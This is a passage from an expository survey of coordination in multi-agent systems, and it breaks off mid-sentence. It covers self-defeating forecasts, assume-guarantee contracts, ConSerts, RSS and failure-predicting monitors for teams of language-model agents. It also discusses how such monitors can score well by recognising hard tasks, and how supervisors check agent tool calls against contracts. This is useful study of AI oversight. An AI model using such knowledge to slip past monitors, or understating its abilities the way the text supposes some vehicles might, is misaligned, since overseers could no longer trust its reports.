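These were design studies, not forecasts during flight, and all the simulated aircraft followed the same design. Mixed systems may be more vulnerable to the most common type of hazard in the researchers' catalogue (41.4% of the total), in which two agents understand the situation differently and have no means of noticing. For example, a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 31,000 feet, but the pilot hears 32,000 and enters that figure in the flight computer. Every part then works correctly, and nobody notices the difference until the aircraft climbs past 31,000 feet.

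### One hundred robots and two charging halls

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose 100 robots need to charge tonight at one of two halls with 50 places each. Seventy are heading for the north hall and 30 for the south hall. A forecasting service correctly predicts that, if none of them changes course, 20 robots will find no place in the north hall and 20 places will stay empty in the south hall. Every robot is programmed to choose the hall forecast to have more free places, so when the service publishes its forecast, the 70 robots heading north switch to the south hall. Fifty robots now find no place there, and the north hall stands empty. If the service then updates its forecast, all 100 will head for the north hall.

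A more accurate prediction would not help, because any forecast the service publishes to these robots will be false. If it predicts more robots in the north or the south, they all go to the other area. If it predicts 50 in each, none of them changes course and the split remains 70 to 30.

The remedy is to stop the robots from all reacting in the same way. If each robot heading north switches with probability 2/7, 20 will switch on average.

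| What the robots do | Robots without a place |
|---|---|
| No forecast, so nobody switches | 20 |
| Everyone follows the forecast | 50 |
| Each robot heading north switches with probability 2/7 | About 3 on average |
| Half of those robots use the random rule and the other half always switch | About 25 on average |
| A booking system assigns the places | 0 |

The random rule is slightly wasteful, since about three robots still end up in a full hall. It also works only if enough makers adopt it. If half of the northbound robots come from a maker whose robots always switch, the result is worse than having no forecast. A booking system removes the waste, but somebody has to run it, every robot has to connect to it and obey it, and charging is no longer decentralised. Each owner could also keep its forecasts private, but this stops working once several owners buy the same forecasting software.

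### Forecasts for teams of language-model agents

Recent research on language-model agents has tried to predict success or failure from statistics instead of full simulations. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, including centralised and decentralised ones, across 260 configurations and six sets of tasks. Its statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of configurations that were not used to build it, whereas a random choice among the five would be right 20% of the time. It was much worse at predicting how well a team would perform, explaining only about 37% of the variation. The model can therefore help someone choose a structure, but it gives little warning that a particular run is going wrong.

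In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a program that monitors a team of agents as it works. After every step, a small language model reads the record so far and either lets the team continue or raises an alarm, naming the faulty step and the agent responsible. The model is meant to catch the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction could have led to success. They trained it on part of a collection of about 2,300 team runs in mathematics, programming and general tasks. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and the researchers created others by inserting an error into a successful run.

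In tests on unseen runs, AgentForesight raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful runs and identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones. On an outside collection of failed runs, AgentForesight identified the right step 57.7% of the time. That collection contains no successful runs, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms on unfamiliar teams. The sample may also be small. The published percentages are consistent with 15 correct answers out of 26 for AgentForesight and 16 out of 43 for another model, which suggests that the models were not all scored on the same runs.

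Dream2Discern, a later program from the same group, predicts only whether the run will eventually fail. During training, it repeatedly makes slight changes to its internal calculations so that the recorded runs are harder to classify, then learns to classify them anyway. The researchers tested two sizes of the program on held-out runs from the AgentForesight collection and on StepShield, a collection of agent runs for safety monitoring. The StepShield test used types of incident absent from the training data.

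| Result for the two sizes | AgentForesight collection | StepShield, new types of incident |
|---|---|---|
| Runs classified correctly | 91.0% and 91.5% | 90.3% and 87.5% |
| Successful runs flagged when the program catches 95% of failures | 39% and 32% | 42% and 53% |

The second row matters more for safety, where missing a failure may be harmful. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs and 100 of them will fail. At the best rate in the table, the program would flag 95 of the failures and about 288 of the successes, so about three in four alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers an automatic check that uses few resources, but not if it stops the team's work.

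A failure predictor can also achieve high accuracy by recognising hard tasks instead of failing runs. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) showed this for single agents in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They used a common score, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9 scores 0.90 without using any information from the runs. It scores 0.5 when only attempts at the same task are compared.

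The same thing happened on a large scale in the collections of repeated runs studied by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual score were between different tasks or different models, and a predictor that knew only how often each model failed at each task scored up to 0.945. When the researchers compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, programs that monitored the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping bad runs early would have saved enough computation to be worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. In one collection, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but by then much of the cost or damage may already have occurred.

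This criticism may apply only partly to AgentForesight and Dream2Discern. Their shared collection includes successful runs alongside copies in which the researchers inserted an error, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain every correct prediction. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and neither program has been tested on repeated attempts by the same team at the same task. Until they are, the 91% result is better evidence that the programs can identify risky tasks than that they can tell when a team has gone wrong.

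Both programs also read the complete record of a team, including every agent's messages and tool use. A developer that runs the whole team can provide this record. But when a purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent, each company has only its own agent's records and the messages the two agents exchanged, and the decisive error may be in the other company's records.

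## Contracts as assumptions and guarantees

A purchasing company cannot read the records of another company's sales agent, but the two companies can agree in advance what each agent will do as long as the other does its part. Engineers call such an agreement a contract. It states what a component needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what the component will do if those needs are met (the guarantee). Each maker can test its own component against its contract without access to the other components, but someone still has to work out what the contracts achieve together.

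### A brake and its contract

Suppose a robot's brake can slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. A robot moving at v metres per second then stops within v²/2 metres. That is 2 metres at 2 metres per second and 4.5 metres at 3 metres per second. The supplier's contract guarantees that the robot stops within 2 metres if its speed is at most 2 metres per second.

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, turn such statements into sets. A behaviour is a complete history of everything that matters, such as the speed at every moment. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A contains the behaviours in which the assumption holds and G those in which the guarantee holds. A component M, treated as the set of behaviours it allows, implements the contract if

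M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. At 3 metres per second, the brake can do anything without breaking its contract. Extending G to include every behaviour outside A therefore doesn't change which components implement the contract. The result is the saturated form, in which equivalent contracts have the same G and are easy to compare. The formulas below use this form.

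A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, meaning that A′ contains A and G′ lies within G. Any component that implements (A′, G′) can then replace one that implements (A, G). For example, a brake that works at up to 2.5 metres per second and stops the robot within 1.8 metres can replace the first brake. A brake that stops it within 1 metre but works only at up to 1.5 metres per second cannot, because the robot may go faster than that.

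### Adding a speed limit

The brake needs something to keep the speed down. Suppose another supplier's speed controller guarantees at most 2 metres per second, on the assumption that the warehouse map marks the aisle as a slow zone. Benveniste and colleagues define the composite of two saturated contracts as follows, where ¬ means "everything outside":

- G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

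The composite guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. One might expect the composite assumption to be simply that both assumptions hold, but this would ask too much of the surroundings, because the controller already provides the low speed that the brake needs. The second part of the formula corrects for this. It adds every behaviour in which a component breaks its contract, since the surroundings have no duty to prevent that. With three yes-or-no facts there are eight cases:

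| Slow zone on map | Speed at most 2 m/s | Stops within 2 m | Controller keeps contract (G₁) | Brake keeps contract (G₂) | In composite guarantee G | In composite assumption A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
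| No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four cases with a slow zone on the map lie in A, so marking the zone is enough to put a case in A. The sixth case also lies in A, but only because the brake has failed, and nobody outside the robot can rely on that. Benveniste and colleagues then remove such internal details. To hide the speed, they keep a case in the assumption only if it belongs there for every speed, and keep it in the guarantee if it belongs there for at least one speed. The result is the contract a buyer would want: if the map marks the aisle as a slow zone, the robot stops within 2 metres.

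Benveniste and colleagues proved that if each component implements its own contract, the components together implement the composite contract. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) adds that the composite is the strongest contract that can be derived from the components' contracts in this way. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that does such calculations on constraints over a system's variables.

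This is a valid way to reason from parts to whole, but the composite may not guarantee what the owner wants. Two robots that each guarantee to stop for obstacles have a valid composite contract, but they can still block each other at a doorway. The owner therefore has to check that the composite refines the global specification. The algebra's conclusions also depend on every component implementing its contract. The maker of a brake can measure this, but the maker of a language-model agent can usually only test a sample of messages, so the agent's guarantee will hold most of the time at best.

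### From single programs to mixed systems

Contracts began with single programs. *Multi-Facets Contract for Modeling and Verifying Heterogeneous Systems* (Khouass, Attiogbé and Messabihi, 2020) summarises Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract", in which a program must meet an operation's preconditions before calling it, and the operation must then meet its postconditions. These conditions describe the start and end of the operation, which is enough if nothing else happens in between.

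When several processes run at once, one can change shared data while another is using it. Cliff Jones addressed this interference in his 1981 doctoral thesis, which *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (2025) cites. In rely-guarantee reasoning, each process has a specification of which changes by others it can tolerate and which changes it may make itself. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Misra and Chandy introduced the approach for safety properties of distributed systems, and Pnueli later expressed it in temporal logic.

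Meanwhile, software engineers extended Meyer's idea to whole components. In *Contract Aware Components, 10 years after*, Beugnard, Jézéquel and Plouzeau (2010) revisit their 1999 proposal, which distinguished four levels of contract: data types, the effect of each operation, the order of operations, and quality of service, such as response time. A stand-off at a doorway is a failure at the third level, and a retry storm is a failure at the fourth. Both can occur even when the components' data types match.

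Car and aircraft makers had begun to buy entire subsystems from suppliers, and errors found late, during integration, caused delays and extra cost. Benveniste and colleagues therefore wanted to go further, with a theory that covered timing and faults as well as function, imposed no single model of computation, and made clear which supplier was responsible for what.

### When each robot relies on the other

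In the braking example, the brake relies on the controller, but the controller does not rely on the brake. Robots at a doorway may rely on each other. Suppose robots A and B agree to take turns, with A first, and a robot's turn lasts until it has left the doorway. If neither ever goes out of turn, they are never in the doorway together. But each robot works out whose turn it is by watching the other, so each supplier can guarantee only that its robot will keep to its turns if the other robot does. Can the owner conclude from these two guarantees that both robots will always keep to their turns?

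This conclusion does not follow from the set formulas. If both robots go out of turn, both assumptions are false, so neither robot has broken its contract. The composite guarantee therefore includes the behaviours in which both robots keep to their turns and those in which neither does.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, solve the problem by reading the contract more strictly. As Abadi and Lamport explain, a plain "if" lets a component violate its guarantee first, provided that its surroundings violate the assumption later. They require instead that the guarantee hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. This suits real robots, which can only react to what has already happened. The argument then goes step by step through time:

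1. At the start, both robots are outside and neither has gone out of turn.
2. Suppose that neither has gone out of turn up to some moment. Both assumptions have held until then, so both guarantees must hold for one more step.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so neither robot ever goes out of turn.

Any violation would have a first moment, and a robot that caused it would have broken its contract while its assumption still held. This reasoning also requires the two guarantees to constrain different processes, a condition that Abadi and Plotkin state precisely in *A Logical View of Composition*. If both suppliers guaranteed only that "the robots will never both be in the doorway, provided that they are never both in the doorway", neither would have committed its own robot to anything.

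The argument fails for the liveness property. Suppose each supplier guarantees that its robot will eventually go through if the other does. Two robots that each wait for the other to go first both satisfy this contract, because neither goes through and so both assumptions are false. The induction does not apply, because there is no moment at which either robot first fails to go through "eventually". Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

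In their own example, one process keeps copying the variable d into c, the other keeps copying c into d, and both variables start at 0. Each process keeps its variable at 0 if the other variable stays at 0, and both stay there. Each process also makes its variable eventually equal 1 if the other variable eventually does, but neither variable ever changes.

One remedy is to break the circle. If A's supplier guarantees that A will go through regardless of what B does, and B's supplier guarantees that B will follow, both get through. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* credits Stark with a proof rule for non-circular liveness guarantees, and McMillan with a later rule for some circular ones.

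Deadlines also help, because they turn the requirement into a safety property. Suppose each robot must get through within two minutes unless the other has already missed that deadline. Neither can have missed it before the two minutes are up, so under the stricter reading each robot must get through in time even if the other has not moved. A robot that only follows others fails this contract, and its supplier can discover this by testing it beside a stationary robot. To keep both robots from entering at the last moment, the suppliers could give A one minute and B two, and make B's guarantee depend on A meeting its deadline.

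### Electing a leader in a home network

COMPASS, a European research project, used contracts to preserve a desired emergent behaviour. Its partner Bang & Olufsen makes televisions and hi-fi equipment that form a network in the home. The devices need a leader to keep a common clock and track what is streaming where. Any device may be switched off, and new ones, including some from other makers, may join at any time, so the devices elect a leader among themselves. Having exactly one leader is the emergent behaviour, because it is a property of the network that no device has alone.

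*Maintaining Emergence in Systems of Systems Integration* (Bryans, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2014) models the minimum behaviour a device must show to take part. It has separate contracts for the transport layer that carries messages and for the roles a device can play, such as streaming and taking part in elections. Under the election contract, a device that switches on is undecided. It can then become a leader or a follower, but must become undecided again before changing from one to the other. Owners can meet the contract however they choose.

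Bryans and colleagues translated these contracts into a formal language and simulated the network. They found that the model could have more than one leader, which violated the requirement for a single leader, although the devices quickly resolved the conflict. This left the team asking whether the model or the requirement was wrong. New devices could join without destroying the behaviour.

According to the abstract of the 2014 report, the resulting specification is sufficient to guarantee a key property of leader election. This property is presumably weaker than "never more than one leader". It might be, for instance, that the network soon returns to one leader after each disturbance. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. Having two leaders for half a second might cause a click in the music, but two robots that both act as if they have right of way could collide in that time.

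A simulation also covers only some of the possible runs. Faldik, Payne and colleagues pointed out this weakness and the limits of the project's model checker in *Modelling System of Systems Interface Contract Behaviour* (2017). They also noted that the project's tools could not check whether two contracts were compatible without running the model. They proposed a method that looks for states in which one component sends a message the other cannot accept.

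In a separate study, *Leadership Election*, Antonino, Oliveira and colleagues did obtain a proof, but of a different property. They checked whether Bang & Olufsen's election algorithm could deadlock. The company's networks can have 32 devices. With two, the whole model had about 1.7 million states and took 11 seconds to check. With three, the check needed more than the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

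Antonino and colleagues therefore looked for conditions they could check on one part at a time. In their pattern, each device sends to all the others in a fixed order and then receives from all of them, and a connection reports a timeout if its sender is off. A device can get stuck only while waiting for a message from another device that is on but has not yet sent it. The waiting device has finished a round of sending more recently than the one it is waiting for. In a circle of waiting devices, each would be ahead of the next and so ahead of itself, which is impossible. If every device and connection fits the pattern, the network cannot deadlock.

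Checking the parts of a 32-device network, 2,048 processes in all, took 86 minutes. The researchers could establish deadlock freedom part by part, although it is not compositional in general. The work also exposed problems in Bang & Olufsen's real program, which the company changed. Fitzgerald, Riddle and colleagues quote the company as saying that it corrected the errors before the algorithm went into its products. The study did not prove that the network always ends up with one leader, and it depended on the company's detailed knowledge of its own algorithm.

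### Interactions that nobody foresaw

One objection to contracts is that people can only write them about interactions they have thought of. For example, a contract about the messages between the temperature controller and the load balancer could have held throughout the overheating incident, because the two programs interacted through the server's temperature, not through messages. The two booksellers' programs likewise followed their rules while their prices climbed.

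Defenders can reply that an assumption can describe an effect without naming its cause. The rule "stop and wait" is sensible only if whatever blocks the way will move. Suppose robot A's supplier writes this assumption as "an obstacle moves within two minutes", thinking of people and pallets. The assumption also fails when the obstacle is another waiting robot, which the supplier never considered, and A can detect the failure once the two minutes are up. Without the written assumption, waiting looks like normal operation. Beugnard and colleagues list four possible reactions to a broken contract: ignore it, reject the request, wait or negotiate.

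How useful the reply is depends on what the assumptions cover. The assumption "My rival does not base its price on mine" would have exposed the booksellers' loop, but only someone who already suspected a loop would have written it. Someone with no such suspicion could have written "My rival charges between 10 and 500 dollars", which would have stopped the prices from reaching four figures. Suppliers can write simple limits like this for every quantity their component depends on, although limits that are too narrow will cause false alarms.

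Some broken assumptions are hard to detect in time. An agent often can't tell whether a partner's report is true, and a robot may discover that the other robot has gone out of turn only when they collide. An assumption that something will "eventually" happen can never be seen to fail, because it could still happen later. The objection is right about influences that no contract mentions, such as the server's temperature. But if an unforeseen cause disturbs a quantity that a contract does mention, the contract gives at least one party a definite point at which to raise an alarm.

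### Splitting a global goal

Composing existing contracts shows what they achieve together. The owner of a fleet usually has the opposite problem of starting with a global goal and no contracts. Each supplier then needs a local contract, and the composite of these contracts must refine the goal.

Sometimes a good split is easy to find. To stop a platoon of cars from amplifying a slowdown, each maker could guarantee that its car's speed won't swing by more than 5 miles per hour if the speed of the car ahead doesn't. The contracts then protect a line of any length and any mixture of makes. The seven car models that Gunter and colleagues tested would fail this contract when following a single car, so testers could find the fault without assembling a platoon.

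The burden of meeting a requirement can often be split in many ways. A robot that must stop within 2 metres can have a speed limit of 2 metres per second and a brake that slows it by 1 metre per second every second. If the limit is 3 metres per second, the brake must slow it by 2.25 metres per second every second. The owner loses time with the first choice and needs a better brake with the second.

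Splitting a goal between systems can also lose part of it. In *Model-based Engineering of Emergence in a Collaborative SoS*, another COMPASS study, Ingram, Payne and colleagues modelled two countries whose road signs slow traffic before an accident near the border. The goal is for speed to fall at a steady rate. The contract requires each country's signs to show lower speeds nearer the accident, and the speed requested from the neighbour to be higher than the target speed at the accident. Suppose the target is 40 kilometres per hour and the first sign past the border shows 60. A request for 110 would satisfy these two conditions, but the signed speed would drop suddenly from 110 to 60 at the border.

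Designers can detect such gaps by composing the contracts and checking the result against the goal, but finding a suitable split automatically is much harder. The underlying task is to determine whether a group of processes has any policies that together satisfy a given temporal logic specification. In 1990, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that no general method can do this, even for two processes, if each receives inputs that the other cannot observe. The specification can require both processes to write out parts of the same long computation on request. Because neither observes the other's requests, they can be sure to agree only by following the computation faithfully. Whether suitable policies exist then depends on whether the computation ever stops, so a general method would also solve the halting problem.

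The task is solvable for a single controller that observes every input, though it takes a lot of computation. The difficulty therefore comes from the partial views that define a decentralised system. Apt and Kozen identified a different difficulty, which concerned fleets of every possible size, whereas the number of agents here is fixed at two.

Designers still have several practical options despite this result. They can limit how much each agent can remember, which leaves finitely many policies to try, though usually far too many to try one by one. They can also restrict the problem. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* avoids partial views, which suits the parts of one machine better than a mixed fleet. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) includes an operation called the quotient for cases where one component is missing.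 An owner with contracts for 19 robots and a goal for all 20 could use such an operation to work out what to require from the supplier of the last one.

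## Contracts agreed and checked at runtime

Two machines that meet for the first time in operation may have only a few seconds to agree on a contract, whereas suppliers can negotiate for months and have their engineers ask each other what a term means. With no engineer present, a program has to read the machines' contracts and decide whether one machine's guarantee covers what the other assumes, which works only if both makers define their terms in the same way. Contract algebra can settle this once, at design time, but a guarantee may fail later because a sensor breaks or fog comes down, so the machines also have to keep checking that their guarantees hold.

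### A robot arm and two scanners

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts, for this situation. A ConSert offers several levels of guarantee, each with its own conditions, whereas an ordinary safety certificate contains one fixed statement. Experts check the argument behind every level in advance, leaving only the conditions to be checked at runtime.

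Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction for practitioners, uses the example of a robot arm that picks parts from boxes while a person works beside it. The process has three stages:

1. **Design time.** The arm's maker works out how much warning the arm needs in order to stop from each speed. The scanner's maker works out how much warning the scanner can give when somebody approaches.
2. **Composition time.** When someone connects the machines, a program compares demands with guarantees. Both must concern the same type of service, and the guaranteed range must cover the demanded one. A machine with a demand that no partner can meet is unable to join.
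3. **Evaluation time.** During operation, a monitor in each machine collects local readings and the partners' current guarantees, works out which of its own guarantees hold, and sends them on.

This calculation, with illustrative numbers, gives the warning time the scanner can guarantee. The standard assumption is that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so they cover 184 millimetres in the 0.115 seconds the scanner takes to respond. Measurement error and reflections add 100 millimetres, and the possibility of a person reaching over the beam of a scanner mounted 30 centimetres above the floor adds 1,080 millimetres. The first 1,364 millimetres of the zone therefore provide no usable warning. A zone of 3 metres leaves 1,636 millimetres, or 1.02 seconds, and a network delay of 0.02 seconds reduces this to 1.00. A second scanner with a zone of 2 metres can guarantee 0.38 seconds.

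Suppose the arm needs 0.8 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.35 seconds from half speed.

| Working scanners | Guaranteed warning | What the arm may do |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 seconds | Work at full speed |
| Only the 2-metre scanner | 0.38 seconds | Work at half speed |
| Neither | None | Stop |

When the 3-metre scanner fails, the arm slows down and keeps working. Without levels, its maker would have had to choose between running it at half speed all the time and stopping it completely at every fault. The margins can be small, though. If the network delay rose to 0.1 seconds, the remaining scanner could guarantee only 0.30 seconds and the arm would have to stop.

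Each monitor takes a majority vote over recent readings so that one bad reading does not cause a downgrade, but voting delays detection. With ten readings a second and a vote over three, the monitor may need 0.2 seconds to detect that a scanner has failed. If somebody walks in at that moment, about 0.8 seconds of warning remain, which is only just enough at full speed. With five readings a second, the remaining warning would be too short. Fraunhofer IESE's risk table also lists a fast approach as a remaining danger, because a running person breaks the assumption about walking speed.

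### Tractors, drones and the question of who is responsible

The designers of ConSerts took their early examples from farming, where a baler can steer the tractor that pulls it. In *WAP*, first published in 2015, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) explain that the products then on sale worked only for fixed pairs of tractor and implement, which the makers had analysed together. With ConSerts, the baler could accept any tractor whose guarantees met its demands. Those demands could be stricter near a playground than in an empty field, and if they were not met, the baler could fall back to a mode without automatic steering. Schneider and colleagues conceded that ConSerts were not yet mature enough.

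The baler's maker takes responsibility for the whole combination. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) generalises this arrangement, so that one system organises the others and is responsible for their joint safety for as long as they cooperate. This reintroduces a temporary central authority, which suits a baler and a tractor, but two robots at a doorway have no reason to accept each other's authority. Nor can they depend on each other, because the composition check does not allow circular dependencies. If each robot requires a guarantee that only the other can give, whichever one tries to join first will fail.

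Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, tested ConSerts on three drones in simulation and in the field. Each drone's certificate combined the reliability of its battery, motors and communication with the accuracy of its navigation. The best navigation level guaranteed an error below 0.5 metres, and a level that relied on other drones guaranteed one below 0.75 metres. Each drone used its certificate to determine whether it could take on extra work, continue, hold its position, return or make an emergency landing. A mission-level program then determined whether to redistribute the work.

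In one test, false messages sent a drone off course. The security monitor detected the attack, and the ConSerts switched the drone to a method in which a neighbour located it by camera. The drone landed safely without GPS. In another test, one drone's battery overheated and its charge fell from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the new system, the drone returned to base for a replacement. With the system, the drone finished the mission at about 510 seconds, and availability was 91% instead of 80%.

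The second result provides little evidence about safety. The drone continued until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, which happened just as the mission ended, so it gained availability by flying on with a failing battery. All three drones were the same model and ran on one control platform. The test therefore shows that certificates can manage a downgrade in flight, but not that machines from different makers can agree on one when they meet.

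The tools have improved. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos built a generator that turns a ConSert into monitoring code, and tried it on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. The lack of agreement between firms is a larger obstacle than the tools. Schneider, Reich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the lack of common formats and protocols for sharing safety information was still holding such systems back.

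### Contracts for agents that cannot talk

ConSerts need a working connection, but mobile robots and cars communicate by radio, which may fail just when they need to agree. Bouroche's doctoral thesis, *Real-Time Coordination of Mobile Autonomous Entities* (Trinity College Dublin, 2007), therefore proposed Comhordú (Irish for "coordination"), a method in which contracts bind the agents before they meet. Each agent can then predict what the others will do even when it has no current information about them.

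A developer starts with a safety constraint on the whole system and assigns responsibility for it to particular agents. Bouroche sets out three kinds of contract, which differ in whether an agent may transfer its responsibility to another and whether there is feedback. A systematic procedure turns the chosen contract into rules that determine which actions are safe for each agent, given what it knows at that moment.

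One of Bouroche's test cases was a pedestrian traffic light, with the constraint that no car may be on the crossing while pedestrians have a green light. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second, takes a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 34 metres to stop. In one possible contract, the light announces by radio that it is about to change, and cars at least 34 metres away must stop. Closer cars drive on and reach the crossing within 2.4 seconds, so the light waits a little longer than that before it lets pedestrians cross.

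No car has to reply, but the announcement must reach every car in time. Comhordú relies on a radio service that reports to the sender how far its messages currently reach. If this information can be a second out of date, a car may travel another 14 metres in that time, so the light needs a range of at least 48 metres. When the range is shorter, the light keeps the pedestrians waiting. A different contract could make the cars responsible by requiring them to slow down unless they have recently received a message that the crossing is closed to pedestrians, in which case radio failures would delay the cars.

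Bouroche modelled this crossing and a second case, in which an emergency vehicle warns traffic of its approach, and concluded that Comhordú could solve problems that earlier coordination models could not. In 2012 Asplund, Bouroche and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to verify that a later coordination protocol was safe at a road junction for any number of vehicles. Both results depend on every vehicle having the contract in advance. A car whose maker never adopted it would drive through despite the light's announcement, and the light would not detect the problem.

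### Committing to a share of the goal

Some global goals concern a total, which no agent can reach alone. In DECIDE, the method from Calinescu and colleagues that avoids one enormous joint model, the agents divide such a goal among themselves:

1. Each component analyses a probabilistic model of itself and summarises what it could contribute and at what cost.
2. It sends this summary to the others.
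3. Each component uses all the summaries to calculate how to divide the goal, and commits to its own share.
4. It adjusts its own settings to deliver that share. If a fault makes this impossible, it sends a new summary and the division starts again.

Suppose three underwater vehicles must take 1,000 measurements an hour between them. A can take up to 500, B up to 400 and C up to 300, and they agree on shares of 400, 350 and 250. A fault then limits B to 250. The three can still take 1,050, so A raises its share to 500. If B fails completely, A and C can take only 800, and the vehicles detect at once that they cannot meet the goal.

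If each vehicle has 100 states, the components check three models of 100 states instead of one joint model of a million. However, the vehicles must all calculate from the same summaries. If A misses B's update, it keeps its old share of 400 while B and C deliver 250 each. The total is then 900, although each vehicle is meeting the commitment it last calculated.

Calinescu, Gerasimou and Banks evaluated DECIDE on simulated underwater vehicles. ENTRUST (2018), a later method from Calinescu and colleagues, updates the documented safety argument for software as the software adapts, but it covers single systems, not groups. DECIDE assumes that components report honestly and optimise the same total. Vehicles with different owners might save their batteries by understating what they can do.

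### Safe distances and rules of the road

Cars from different makers already meet as strangers, and they rarely have time to negotiate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. RSS turns some principles of careful driving into formulas, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly. The minimum distance to the car in front is

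d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car may take ρ seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate by as much as a, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8, the distance is about 43 metres.

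The proposal's central claim is that no collision occurs if every car complies. If all distances are safe at one moment, and every car responds as required when a distance becomes too short, the cars are still safe at the next moment. This argument resembles Abadi and Lamport's reasoning about robots that take turns.

The proof holds only if its assumptions about other cars are true. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than B allows, and the rear car would need 68 metres. Two makers can also both comply with RSS while assuming different values. A maker that assumes the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s² would keep only 35 metres, which is 8 metres too few behind a car that can brake at 8 m/s². RSS therefore works as a contract only if makers agree on its parameters as well as its formulas. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses this by setting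 out which assumptions about other road users a safety model should take into account.

Fixed parameters can also be too cautious. Schneider, Reich and colleagues point out that human drivers often break the RSS rules in ordinary traffic, so a car that insists on them may brake or hold back without being any safer. They suggest adjusting the parameters at runtime to suit the risk and what each vehicle can currently do. In the first example, a car that could guarantee braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 would need only 24 metres, but an error in that guarantee would then be dangerous.

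Cars can keep a safe distance from each other and still never reach their destinations. In *Contract-based Design*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Phan-Minh (2021) sought to guarantee both safety and liveness, which means that the cars eventually arrive. An assume-guarantee profile describes how a car ranks its requirements, for example collision avoidance first, then traffic law, then comfort. If other cars know this ranking, they can predict which requirement the first car will give up when it cannot meet them all.

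Phan-Minh and three colleagues then developed a protocol, published in a robotics journal in 2023, for cars that move in small steps on a simplified road network. Each car chooses an intended move, and rules of precedence decide which car goes when those moves conflict. Every car always keeps a safe backup move available. The researchers proved that cars following the protocol never collide and eventually reach their destinations, and they tested it in simulation. As with RSS, the proof requires every car to comply. The protocol's model is less realistic than that of RSS because it leaves out continuous motion.

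The thesis also addresses a weakness that all these contracts share: an ordinary contract requires nothing more of a component once an assumption fails, which is when its partners most need to know what it will do. Phan-Minh's "reactive contracts" specify which assumptions and guarantees apply after a failure. ConSerts achieve something similar with their levels. Phan-Minh noted that applications of contract theory beyond toy examples were still quite limited.

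### When the instructions are prose

A language-model agent's instructions may be as vague as "be careful with refunds", which is harder for a program to check than a number such as a braking distance. The same agent can also respond differently to the same request. Several designs from 2026 deal with the vague instructions by checking the agent's tool calls. A call to pay a refund, for example, has an amount and a recipient that a program can read.

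*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a supervisor that applies assume-guarantee contracts to the sequence of tool calls. In its example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantees that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. Because an agent's behaviour varies, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a class of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct answer, so declining to act or passing the case to a person can also satisfy the contract. The AgentBound framework, presented in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), adds cryptographic signatures and version numbers. A stranger could use these to establish which rules an agent's owner has set, but whether the agent obeys them depends on enforcement and sanctions.

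Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework that Varun Bhardwaj introduced in 2026, addresses randomness directly. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the sequel from August of that year, set out the definitions in full. A contract contains:

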